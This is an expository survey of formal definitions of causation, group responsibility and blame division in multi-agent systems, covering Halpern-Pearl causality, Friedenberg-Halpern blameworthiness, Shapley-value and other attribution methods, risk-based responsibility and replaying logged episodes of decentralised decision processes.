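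*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) summarises Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause in three conditions. The cause and the effect both occurred, the effect depends on the cause in a suitable counterfactual sense, and the cause has no unnecessary parts. The second condition has several versions. In Halpern's most recent one, we may hold other variables at their actual values while we change the supposed cause.

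In this example, the model has variables for the two throws and for whether each stone hits the bottle. Billy's stone hits if he throws and Suzy's stone has not already hit. If we hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit, and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw was a cause. If we suppose instead that Billy had not thrown, the bottle breaks whatever else we hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause.

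Baier and colleagues object that Billy's stone missed as a consequence of the two throws, not because anyone decided it would. They want to assign responsibility by comparing agents' choices only with the choices of other agents. On their causal definition, neither child could have saved the bottle alone, so the two form a minimal coalition and are equally responsible. They support this with the example of two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Physics may determine which bullet arrives first, but Baier and colleagues think we would hold both morally and legally responsible.

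Suzy's stone broke the bottle and Billy's did not, and a theory of causation should be able to distinguish the two, as Halpern and Pearl's does. Criminal law often makes a similar distinction between murder and attempted murder. Their definition also does not excuse the slower assassin, because Halpern's measure of blame depends on what the agents believed. Each assassin expected his own shot to decide whether the victim lived, so each can be highly blameworthy although only one caused the death. Halpern and Pearl give the better answer about which bullet killed the victim, but equal treatment is right when judging how badly each assassin behaved, because the order in which the bullets arrived should not affect that judgment.

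A harder case for Halpern and Pearl's definition involves a bodyguard who puts an antidote in his employer's coffee. A friend who wants the bodyguard to look important adds poison, but only because he has seen the antidote go in. The employer was never in danger, yet Baier and colleagues report that every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival. This is because the definition allows one to hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, in which case the employer dies. On Baier and colleagues' definition, the bodyguard is not individually responsible for the survival, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

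### When the members could not coordinate

The main objection to all three of Baier and colleagues' definitions is that the members of a coalition may have had no means of acting together. Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern address this in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* with an example in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each overfishes too. Any 91 of them could have saved the fish by holding back, so any 91 form a minimal coalition on Baier and colleagues' forward definition, even if no two fishermen speak the same language.

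Friedenberg and Halpern start from a formula for individuals that Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. In slightly simplified form, a person who took one action instead of another has degree of blameworthiness

δ × (N − extra cost) / N.

Here δ is how much less likely the person believed the harm would have been under the alternative, or zero if they believed it would have been no less likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the person, or zero if it would have cost no more. Costs can include effort, time, distress and danger. N is a number greater than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result across all the alternatives.

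Suppose N is 1,000 and holding back would have cost a fisherman 1 unit of income. He believes that the chance of the fish dying out is 0.990 if he overfishes and 0.989 if he does not. His degree of blameworthiness is 0.001 × 999/1,000, or about 0.001. The degrees of all 100 fishermen add up to only about 0.1.

For a group, Friedenberg and Halpern keep the same formula but use it to compare two probability distributions over outcomes instead of two actions. One is the actual distribution, and the other is one the group could have brought about by coordinating. The extra cost includes the cost of organising and of what the members then do. Suppose the fishermen could have installed sensors and fined anyone who overfished, lowering the chance of losing the fish from 0.99 to 0.19. Then δ is 0.8. Suppose also that fishing less would have cost them 100 units of income.

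If they live in one village and could have set up the scheme for another 100 units, the group's degree of blameworthiness is

0.8 × (1,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.64.

If they share no language and setting it up would have cost 850 units, the degree is

0.8 × (1,000 − 950) / 1,000 = 0.04.

The group's degree is also the highest value over all its alternatives, so a modest plan can raise it. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a fisherman who thinks that taking everyone out on a boat would make them feel more responsible for the lake. If the trip would have lowered the chance of losing the fish to 0.69 at a total extra cost of 100, its value is 0.3 × 900/1,000 = 0.27. The villagers' degree stays at 0.64, but that of the group with no common language rises from 0.04 to 0.27.

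A group's responsibility depends on whether it could have taken a step, regardless of whether its members wanted to. The fishermen might have refused to pay for lobbying politicians to limit the catch, but lobbying was still an option. Smaller groups can be blameworthy too, for instance if a few powerful fishermen could have imposed fines on the rest.

Friedenberg and Halpern do not impose a minimality condition. They require a group to be at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it, because the larger group could have left the coordinating to the smaller one. The Shapley value then assigns no blame to a member who adds nothing to any group's blameworthiness.

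The answer to the objection is good in principle, but it depends heavily on one number. Friedenberg and Halpern assign a cost to each possible result rather than model how people come to coordinate, because a full model would be too complicated. They also allow each agent only one action. If a company's managers had stopped holding safety meetings, coordination might therefore have a high cost on the day of an accident, and the company might get a low degree of blameworthiness. One would have to separately assess the earlier decision to stop the meetings.

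### Whose beliefs and whose costs

The formula requires a set of beliefs and costs, and Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose they should be. For an individual, the obvious choice is the person's own beliefs. These would excuse a drunk driver who sincerely thought he was safe to drive, so in such cases they suggest using the beliefs the person ought to have had. The choice is harder for a group because it is unclear what a group's beliefs would be. One can use a single member's beliefs, or society's view of what it would have been reasonable to believe.

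The choice of whose beliefs to use can change the result considerably. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote against it. One of the five thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that each member who applied social pressure would raise everyone's chance by 5 percentage points. For the same votes and outcome, the committee's degree of blameworthiness for the bill's failure is 0.39 on her beliefs and about 0.32 on those of a member who thought pressure would add only 3 points. It is 0.56 on the beliefs of a member who thought the others started at 40%, because pressure could have achieved more.

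Costs raise a similar problem. If we judge a group by its own view of its costs, a company that minds losing profit more than its competitors do is less blameworthy for the same pollution. That seems wrong, which is a reason to use a public standard for costs, at least when the harm falls on outsiders. Using each member's own beliefs makes more sense when we are deciding how to treat that member, since people can act only on what they know.

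Some groups may have justified beliefs of their own. In *Pragmatic encroachment and justified group belief*, Biebel (2023) argues that what an agent is justified in believing depends partly on the stakes, which can differ between a group and its members. A group might therefore need stronger evidence than any of its members to be justified in believing, for example, that a ship is ready to sail. This is more plausible for a shipping company than for a hundred strangers on a lake.

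### Responsibility for risk

So far a group could be responsible only if the harm occurred. The law is not always so lenient: drunk driving is an offence even if the driver gets home safely. Gladyshev and colleagues' 2023 paper extends group responsibility to such cases by replacing the harm with an unacceptable risk of harm. A group is responsible for exceeding a risk threshold if

- the probability of the harm is above the threshold,
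- the group had a strategy that would have kept it at or below the threshold whatever the others did, and
- no smaller part of the group had such a strategy.

In one example, Alice leaves a party and can take a taxi, with a 1% chance of an accident, or drive home drunk, with a 5% chance. The risk threshold is 2%. She is responsible for exceeding it if she drives, even if she arrives safely, but not if she takes the taxi, even if it crashes.

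The threshold can also determine which group is responsible. Suppose two self-driving cars both drive fast, which creates a 6% risk of a collision. The risk would be 3% if one drove slowly and 1% if both did. With a threshold of 2%, neither car could have kept the risk low enough alone, so the two are responsible as a pair. With a threshold of 4%, either car could have done so by slowing down, so each is responsible individually. The pair is then not responsible because it is no longer minimal.

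Gladyshev and colleagues later became less satisfied with thresholds. In their 2026 paper, they point out that laws against endangering others usually do not specify a probability, and they formalise two alternatives. Under the first, a group is responsible if it failed to make the risk as low as it could. Under the second, it is responsible only if it raised the risk above its starting level and could have avoided doing so.

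The lowest-risk rule and the raised-risk rule each work well in one of Gladyshev and colleagues' examples and badly in the other. In the first, a medical adviser has a patient with a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and can prescribe treatments that lower this to 55%, 30% or 10%. The adviser should be responsible for choosing either of the two worse treatments, and the lowest-risk rule gives this result. Under the raised-risk rule the adviser is never responsible, because even the worst treatment slightly lowers the risk. In the second, a self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its present speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and zero if it pulls into a car park. The lowest-risk rule makes the car responsible even for continuing at its present speed, while the raised-risk rule makes it responsible only for speeding up. Gladyshev and colleagues conclude that different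 settings need different definitions of responsibility.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) also includes responsibility for making a harm more likely when, by luck, the harm does not happen. It gives a value to each decision by a member of the group, then combines these values into a figure for the group. No method of doing this satisfies all the conditions the paper lists as desirable, so it singles out two that satisfy as many as possible.

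### Coalitions and organised groups

A coalition in these models need not be able to think or decide. A "group agent", as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use the term, must be organised so that it has beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them fairly consistently. On their view, a group agent can bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company with a board, records and a chain of command may meet these conditions. Its official judgement may differ from what most of its members think, as happens in some committee votes.

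Any 91 of the 100 fishermen meet none of these conditions. They have no procedure for forming a joint view of the lake, and nobody could ask them, as a body, to explain themselves. There are also nearly two trillion such coalitions, each with the same claim to be the responsible one. Blame for what a mere coalition failed to prevent must therefore fall on its members. Baier and colleagues accept this from the start and assign responsibility to individuals.

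A group agent can be blamed separately from its members. One can fine the ferry company, require it to change how it checks its ships, and hold it to account years later, after the people who ran it have left. A group's organisation also affects how much blame it deserves. A company has already done most of the work of coordinating its members, so under Friedenberg and Halpern's formula it will usually be more blameworthy than a crowd of strangers who could have prevented the same harm.

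Many groups have only some of the capacities of a rational individual. *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility* (Knudsen 2023) argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on groups that have all of them, when we also feel resentment and indignation toward groups that lack some. If Knudsen is right, a mob with no leader or decision procedure may be a proper target of blame. None of the formal definitions can settle this, because they treat a mob and a company alike if both have the same available strategies, apart from the cost of coordination.

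## Dividing a group's responsibility into individual shares

Suppose factories A, B and C dumped 20, 10 and 10 kg of pollutant into the river. A and B together could have saved the fish, and so could A and C, but the tests for groups don't determine how much blame each factory deserves. The two best-known measures divide the blame differently. One is based on how close each agent came to deciding the outcome, and the other on each agent's share of the group's power to prevent it.

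### How close an agent came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six who voted for him was decisive. If he wins 11–0, nobody was, and each voter seems less responsible for the result. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the agent's act decisive. Each of the six voters in the close election has k = 0 and degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote mattered, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. An agent whose act was not a cause at all has degree 0. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites research showing that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

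On the river, A was not decisive, because B and C dumped 20 kg between them. If B had held back, A's choice would have decided whether the fish lived, so k = 1 and A's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, B and C each have a degree of 1/2. The degrees add up to 3/2 here and to 6 in the close election, so they are not shares of a whole.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his method in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It starts from a value function, which assigns a number to each coalition. In the river example, we can assign 1 to a coalition that could have saved the fish and 0 to any other. We then imagine the factories joining a coalition one at a time and credit each with the value it adds. Three factories can join in six different orders.

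| Order of joining | Factory whose arrival makes the coalition able to save the fish |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A makes the difference in four of the six orders and B and C in one each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Since listing every order soon becomes impractical, the usual formula groups together the orders in which the same agents arrive before agent i:

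share of i = sum, over every coalition S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v is the value function. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the value i adds by joining S.

Shapley showed that this is the only method that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

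- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two agents who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add two value functions together, each agent's share of the result is the sum of their two separate shares.

The river example shows why the axioms allow only one set of shares. In a simpler value function, a coalition scores 1 if it contains both A and B. C adds nothing, A and B are interchangeable, and the total is 1, so the shares for A, B and C must be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If a coalition instead scores 1 for containing both A and C, the shares must be 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Adding these two functions gives the value function for the river, except that the coalition of all three scores 2 instead of 1. To correct this, we subtract a function that gives 1 to the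 full coalition alone, for which the shares must be 1/3 each. By additivity, A's share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

### Why the two measures disagree

Chockler and Halpern's degree depends only on the size of the smallest minimal coalition to which an agent belongs. Each factory belongs to a pair that could have saved the fish, so each has degree 1/2, even though A belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value takes every coalition into account, and it gives A four times as much as B because B and C could not have saved the fish without A.

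The Shapley value can also hide differences in how much each person's choice mattered. Suppose all eleven members of a board vote for a harmful plan. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6 if the plan needed only a majority, and 1 if it needed a unanimous vote, because each member could then have stopped it alone. The Shapley value is 1/11 in both cases, because eleven interchangeable people must get equal shares of the same total. Chockler and Halpern's measure is therefore better for judging how much one person's choice mattered, and the Shapley value is better for comparing the members of a group. Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value to assign individual responsibility because it is familiar and standard, but they acknowledge that there are other measures.

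### A crash on an icy road

In the river example, a coalition either could or could not have saved the fish. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to harms that an agent can only make more or less likely. In its main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, and each can brake or not. If they brake, car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop and car 2 has a 60% chance. They crash if neither stops.

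Suppose neither brakes, so a crash is certain. Mu and Najib hold the actions of a coalition's members fixed and let everyone else do whatever makes a crash least likely. The coalition's value is the resulting probability of a crash.

| Coalition | What the other cars do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cars** | there are no others | 1 |
| **Car 1** | car 2 brakes, and fails to stop 60% of the time | 0.6 |
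| **Car 2** | car 1 brakes, and fails to stop 20% of the time | 0.2 |
| **Nobody** | both brake, and both fail to stop 12% of the time | 0.12 |

If car 1 joins first, it raises the value from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If it joins second, it raises the value from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. Its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. Neither car is assigned the other 0.12, because the cars would still have run that risk if both had braked.

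Car 1 has the larger share because it was better able to stop. Mu and Najib find this reasonable, since an agent that could easily have avoided a crash has less excuse for not doing so. But the model takes the cars' abilities as given. If the owner of car 1 had let its brakes wear until they also failed 60% of the time, the car's share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. To avoid rewarding neglect, the model would have to include maintenance as an earlier choice.

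### Choosing a baseline

A coalition's value depends on what we assume the agents outside it do. Mu and Najib assume that these agents minimise the harm, because all the agents would, in hindsight, prefer to have avoided it. A coalition is then responsible for the risk that its members' conduct made unavoidable.

The shares depend on what outsiders are assumed to do. If outsiders did their worst, a crash would be certain for every coalition, including the empty one, so neither car would add anything and both shares would be zero. Mu and Najib do not propose this baseline. For outcomes that people want, they also suggest assuming that outsiders do their best, which in that case means making the outcome as likely as possible.

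A third option is to assume that outsiders behave as people ordinarily do. Suppose ordinary drivers brake half the time on such a road. The risk would then be 0.48 if both cars behaved ordinarily, 0.8 if only car 1 was certain not to brake, and 0.6 if only car 2 was. The shares fall to 0.36 for car 1 and 0.16 for car 2, and the remaining 0.48 counts as the normal risk of driving. A car that always braked would get a negative share, which one could read as credit. This baseline resembles the standard of reasonable care in negligence law, but it excuses even dangerous conduct if it is common.

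One could also keep outsiders' actions as they were and score each coalition by how far it could have reduced the risk. Car 1 alone could have reduced it by 0.8, car 2 alone by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. The Shapley shares are again 0.64 and 0.24. The two methods always give the same shares because a coalition's score under this method equals the value of the whole group minus the value that Mu and Najib's method gives to everyone outside the coalition. Each order of joining therefore gives the same contributions as the reverse order does under Mu and Najib's method.

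### Agents that care about their share

Mu and Najib also consider agents that know how responsibility will be divided and take it into account. Each agent's utility is its expected reward minus its weighted share of responsibility. Mu and Najib then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

In Mu and Najib's example, the weight is 10. Car 1 gets a reward of 3 for braking and 2 for not braking. Car 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash reduces car 1's reward by 3 and car 2's by 1. They report an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625.

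These figures illustrate the method, but they are not a reliable result about the junction because they rest on coalition values that conflict with the earlier ones. They imply a value of 0 for the two cars together if neither brakes, although a crash is then certain. With the earlier values, and with the penalty for a crash subtracted from the reward, car 1 always brakes, since braking both earns a higher reward and lowers the risk. Car 2 gains 1.92 on average by not braking and takes on a responsibility share of only 0.08, so it will brake only if the weight is above 24. How the cars behave therefore depends largely on the weight, and the theory gives no guidance on setting it.

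### Blame as an incentive

If agents respond to blame, a method of dividing it should not punish them for improving. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) examines this for teams that make a series of decisions and share the reward. Each agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The blame to be divided is the difference between the team's expected reward under the best joint policy and its expected reward under the actual one. A coalition's value is the improvement its members could have made while everyone else's policies stayed the same.

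Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with several alternatives. Under marginal contribution, each agent's blame is the improvement it could have made alone. The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what an agent adds to each coalition it could join, giving every coalition the same weight. Their own method, average participation, divides the improvement each coalition could have made equally among the members who add something to at least one coalition, then averages the results over all coalitions.

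When all three factories have dumped, the methods give the following results.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marginal contribution** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| **Banzhaf index** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| **Average participation** | 4/21 | 5/42 | 5/42 | 3/7 |

Marginal contribution assigns no blame because no factory could have saved the fish alone. The Banzhaf index assigns more than the total blame, and average participation assigns less than half of it. A fifth method assigns as much blame as possible without giving any coalition more than the amount by which it could have improved the outcome. In this example, it also gives every factory zero.

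Triantafyllou and colleagues check each method against a list of desirable properties.

| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the possible improvement | no | yes | no | yes |
| Total blame equals the possible improvement | no | yes | no | weaker version |
| Agents who contribute equally get equal blame | yes | yes | yes | yes |
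| An agent who adds nothing gets no blame | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blame rises with what an agent adds to coalitions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An agent that performs better never gets more blame | yes | no | no | weaker version |

The last property, performance monotonicity, is new in their work. Under it, an agent's blame does not increase if the agent switches to a policy that earns the team at least as much while the other agents keep their policies. They prove that no method can satisfy this property together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition.

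The proof uses two agents who each choose action 0, 1 or 2 once. The team's reward is 0 if both choose 0, and 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination gives 0.9. If both choose 0, either could have raised the reward to 2 by choosing 2, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets a blame of 1. If agent 1 instead chooses 1 and agent 2 still chooses 0, the reward rises to 0.9. Agent 1 could have raised it by a further 1.1 by choosing 2, but agent 1's choice of 1 means that agent 2 could not have raised it with any other action. Agent 2 therefore gets no blame, and agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its choice increased the reward.

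Average participation correctly lowers agent 1's blame from 1 in the original case to about 0.73 after the improvement. But if the other combinations earned 0.1 instead of 0.9, agent 1's blame would wrongly rise from 1 to about 1.27. The guarantee for average participation covers only changes that leave the same agents able to contribute, and here agent 2 can no longer contribute.

### Testing the methods in simulations

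Triantafyllou and colleagues ran two simulations. In one, two agents control a single figure moving across a grid of 64 cells toward a goal worth 1 point. Hazardous cells carry a penalty of half a point. One agent steers but has a flawed view of some cells' penalties. The other can override it but loses 0.05 points each time, and plans its overrides using an estimate of how often the steering agent will choose well. When that estimate is correct, the overriding agent is doing the best it can, so it ought to receive the least blame. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned it the least blame, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

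The other simulation tests the methods on a task where agents must coordinate. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. At each step, the team gains a point if the total weight of the agents on the lower path reaches a threshold, and loses a point otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues set the threshold at 1, 7, 9 or 10, so that success takes at least one, two, three or four agents respectively. All four agents always choose the upper path. These settings are enough to calculate the total blame each method assigns, as a multiple of the possible improvement.

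| Fewest agents needed | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Average participation assigns little blame for failures of coordination. If four agents could have succeeded only by acting together, they would share less than a tenth of the blame, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about the problem of many hands. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not claim that any one method is best.

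### When the agents' policies are uncertain

In practice, an investigator can only estimate agents' policies from their behaviour. The simplest approach treats the estimate as correct, but in the simulations this typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the size of the possible error. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a cautious approach inspired by the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. For each agent separately, they calculate the blame under every policy consistent with the evidence and assign the lowest figure.

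Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these approaches with estimated probabilities that could be off by 1 to 20 percentage points. The cautious approach never assigned anyone too much blame, but the total blame it assigned fell as uncertainty grew. A cautious version of marginal contribution assigned no blame at all even for fairly small errors. Average participation stayed closest to the result it would have given with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more blame overall. They acknowledge that too little blame also does harm, because it lets agents off lightly for bad conduct.

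The cautious version of the Shapley value also takes longer to compute. With four agents, it took about 92 seconds on a laptop, compared with about 2 for the ordinary version. Both must go through every coalition, and each additional agent doubles the number of coalitions, so the simulations do not show that these methods would be practical for large systems.

### Do the axioms single out one fair division?

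In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern argue for dividing a group's blameworthiness by the Shapley value. They require efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that an agent who contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in another should get at least as much blame in the first. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions. His characterization has the advantage of not requiring additivity, which is mathematically convenient but hard to defend as a principle of fairness.

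The theorem is correct, but it does not show that the Shapley value is the only fair division. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that average participation is likewise the only method satisfying a different list of axioms. Uniqueness is a reason to choose a method only for someone who accepts all of its axioms, and anyone who wants blame to encourage good performance has a reason to reject the efficiency axiom.

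Someone who accepts all of Shapley's axioms still has to choose a value function. When only B and C dump, one possible function gives a coalition 1 if it could save the fish whatever the others did. The shares are then still 2/3 for A, which did not pollute, and 1/6 each for B and C. Another function gives a coalition 1 if it could save the fish given what the others actually did. A's share is then 0, and B and C have 1/2 each. Both divisions satisfy every axiom, so the axioms do not rule out the first value function, which unfairly blames A.

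Individual shares of blameworthiness also depend on beliefs and costs. In Friedenberg and Halpern's committee of seven, one opponent of the bill had a share of 0.073 if changing her vote cost 2,000 units and 0.120 if it cost 500. Another opponent, with the same 2,000-unit cost, thought social pressure would have been less effective. Her beliefs made the group less blameworthy but raised her own share to 0.079, because her vote mattered more when persuasion was less promising. A member who voted for the bill still had a share of 0.022, because she could have done more to persuade the others.

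Responsibility also depends on how the harm is described. Mu and Najib point out that nobody is responsible for the outcome "crash or no crash", since it was bound to happen, although somebody may be responsible for the crash. They also claim to prove that an agent's share never falls when the harm is defined more broadly, as long as the broader harm was avoidable. A small example contradicts this. Alice decides whether to release a pollutant, and Bob decides whether a sluice will send it to the north or south lake. She releases it and he chooses north. If the harm is the death of fish in the north lake, each could have prevented it and each has a share of 1/2. If the harm is the death of fish in either lake, only Alice could have prevented it, so her share rises to 1 and Bob's falls to 0.

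Shares depend on the differences between coalitions' values, so raising every coalition's value does not necessarily raise every agent's share, as the proof mistakenly assumes it does. Here, the broader harm makes Alice's choice sufficient on its own, without Bob's. The shares seem reasonable in both cases.

A further objection to every method that looks only at consequences is that it ignores whether agents followed the rules. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash between two drivers, both below the speed limit. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash. The other broke no rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. Their approach assigns more blame to the law-abiding driver, and they suggest combining it with assessing whether each agent followed the rules.

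### Must the shares add up to the whole?

Efficiency treats responsibility as a fixed amount, so one agent can have more only if others have less. This is right for some purposes, such as dividing a bill. If restocking the river costs £60,000 and the three factories must pay for it, the Shapley value gives shares of £40,000, £10,000 and £10,000. Friedenberg and Halpern report that the economists Ferey and Dehez used the Shapley value to divide damages when each wrongdoer's contribution to the loss depended on what earlier wrongdoers had done. The results agreed well with some earlier court decisions.

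Blame does not seem to divide into shares of a fixed total. Suppose a bomb goes off only if two people both turn their keys, and both do. The Shapley value gives each a share of 1/2. If the bomb had needed ten keys, each share would be 1/10, although each person could still have prevented the explosion by refusing. Recruiting more accomplices should not make a murderer less to blame. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this problem by giving each person a degree of responsibility of 1, however many keys there are, because each person's refusal would have prevented the explosion.

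Their measure has a similar problem when each person's action is enough to cause the outcome on its own. If ten assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each has degree of responsibility 1/10. Their degree of blame, which takes an agent's beliefs into account, gives a better answer if each assassin thought he was acting alone, because each then has degree of blame 1, for a total of 10. But if the ten planned the killing together, each knew about the other nine shots and has degree of blame 1/10 again. On this measure, conspirators become less blameworthy by adding redundant shooters to their plan, which is hard to accept.

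Under the legal rule of joint and several liability, an injured person can recover full damages from any one of the defendants, who may then seek contributions from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern ask whether this means that each defendant is fully blameworthy. They think it more likely that courts consider other factors when deciding who pays, and that degrees of blameworthiness matter when the defendants divide the payment among themselves. Their explanation is plausible for damages, since the rule protects victims when one defendant has no money or cannot be found, but it does not show that blame itself must be divided.

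The philosopher David Cooper went further in 1968 and argued that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members. He compared it to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed contribution by each. Friedenberg and Halpern recognise that he would probably reject efficiency in such cases. The Shapley value would still assign each member a share, so being able to calculate shares is not evidence that the responsibility was divisible.

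## Finding responsible agents in a record of many steps

The methods described so far start from a table or tree of everything the agents could have done. After an accident, an investigator often has only a log of what they did. The agents may have acted dozens of times, each seeing only part of the situation and reacting to the others, and chance may have affected events throughout. To apply the but-for test to one action in the log, the investigator has to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, including how the other agents would have reacted.

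### Replaying an episode

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) treats a record of many steps as one run of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, each agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the world's current state. The agent updates its information state, which is everything it uses to decide, and chooses an action according to its policy. The agents' actions and chance together determine the next state.

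A Dec-POMDP gives only the probabilities of events. It can show that factory B usually dumps when factory A does, but not what B would have done on a particular day if A had not dumped. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite the process as a structural causal model, in which each random event becomes a fixed equation with a hidden noise variable. Once the noise variables have values, the model produces only one sequence of events.

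An investigator can then replay the episode in three steps:

1. Infer from the log which values of the noise could have produced it.
2. Replace the action in question with an alternative.
3. Run the equations again with the same noise, letting the other agents follow their policies.

Suppose factories A and B each hold 20 kg of pollutant, enough to kill the fish, and B can see what A does. B dumps 60% of the time when A dumps and 30% of the time when A holds back. One way to model this is to draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and have B dump if u is below 0.6 when A dumps, or below 0.3 when A holds back. If the log shows that both factories dumped, u must have been below 0.6. Half of those values are also below 0.3, so B would still have dumped with probability 1/2 if A had held back. This is higher than the usual 30% because the log is evidence that B was inclined to dump that day.

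### Causes and reactions

A replay shows what would have changed, but deciding which actions were causes still requires a definition of a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues give two examples in which existing definitions fail because agents react to what has already happened.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and will use the second only if the water is not yet poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. If we change only that action, he poisons the water at the second chance, so to save the victim we must also keep him from poisoning it then. The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, therefore treats his leaving the water alone the second time as part of the cause of death.

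The other is a variant of the bodyguard story. The bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this puts poison in the wine. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us hold the poison in the wine fixed and move the antidote there, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

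Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have reversed the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would have been in the same information state in the replay as in the log. Otherwise it is a contingency, meaning a change needed for the cause to make a difference. The assassin's first poisoning is the cause, and his later choice to leave the water alone is a contingency. The bodyguard is not a cause, because changing the other assassin's choice would have been enough to reverse the outcome.

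To measure responsibility, they adapt Chockler and Halpern's degree. An agent's degree is the number of its own actions in the cause, divided by the number of actions in the cause and the contingency together, for whichever cause gives the highest result. The assassin with two chances gets 1/2, but he would get 1 if he had planned to poison the water only once. Since a backup plan should not make a murderer less responsible, they propose leaving an agent's own contingencies out of the count, so the assassin gets 1 either way. This change only covers an agent's own backup actions. If a second assassin had been waiting to poison the water in case the first did not, the first assassin's degree would still be 1/2.

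They also propose averaging over all the causes instead of taking the highest result, and test this on the card game TeamGoofspiel. Two teams of two players hold cards numbered from 1 upward. In each round a prize card is turned up, all four players choose a card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. The agents under investigation form one team, and the model treats the other team as part of the environment.

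In a game where each player had five cards, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every player matched each prize with a card of the same value, so the game ended 0–0. Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 minimal ways the agents could have won. For instance, the first agent could have opened with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5. This would have lost the first prize but kept a high card to use against opponents who play lower when ahead. Both agents could also have played a 1 instead of a 4 in the second round, though neither change would have been enough alone.

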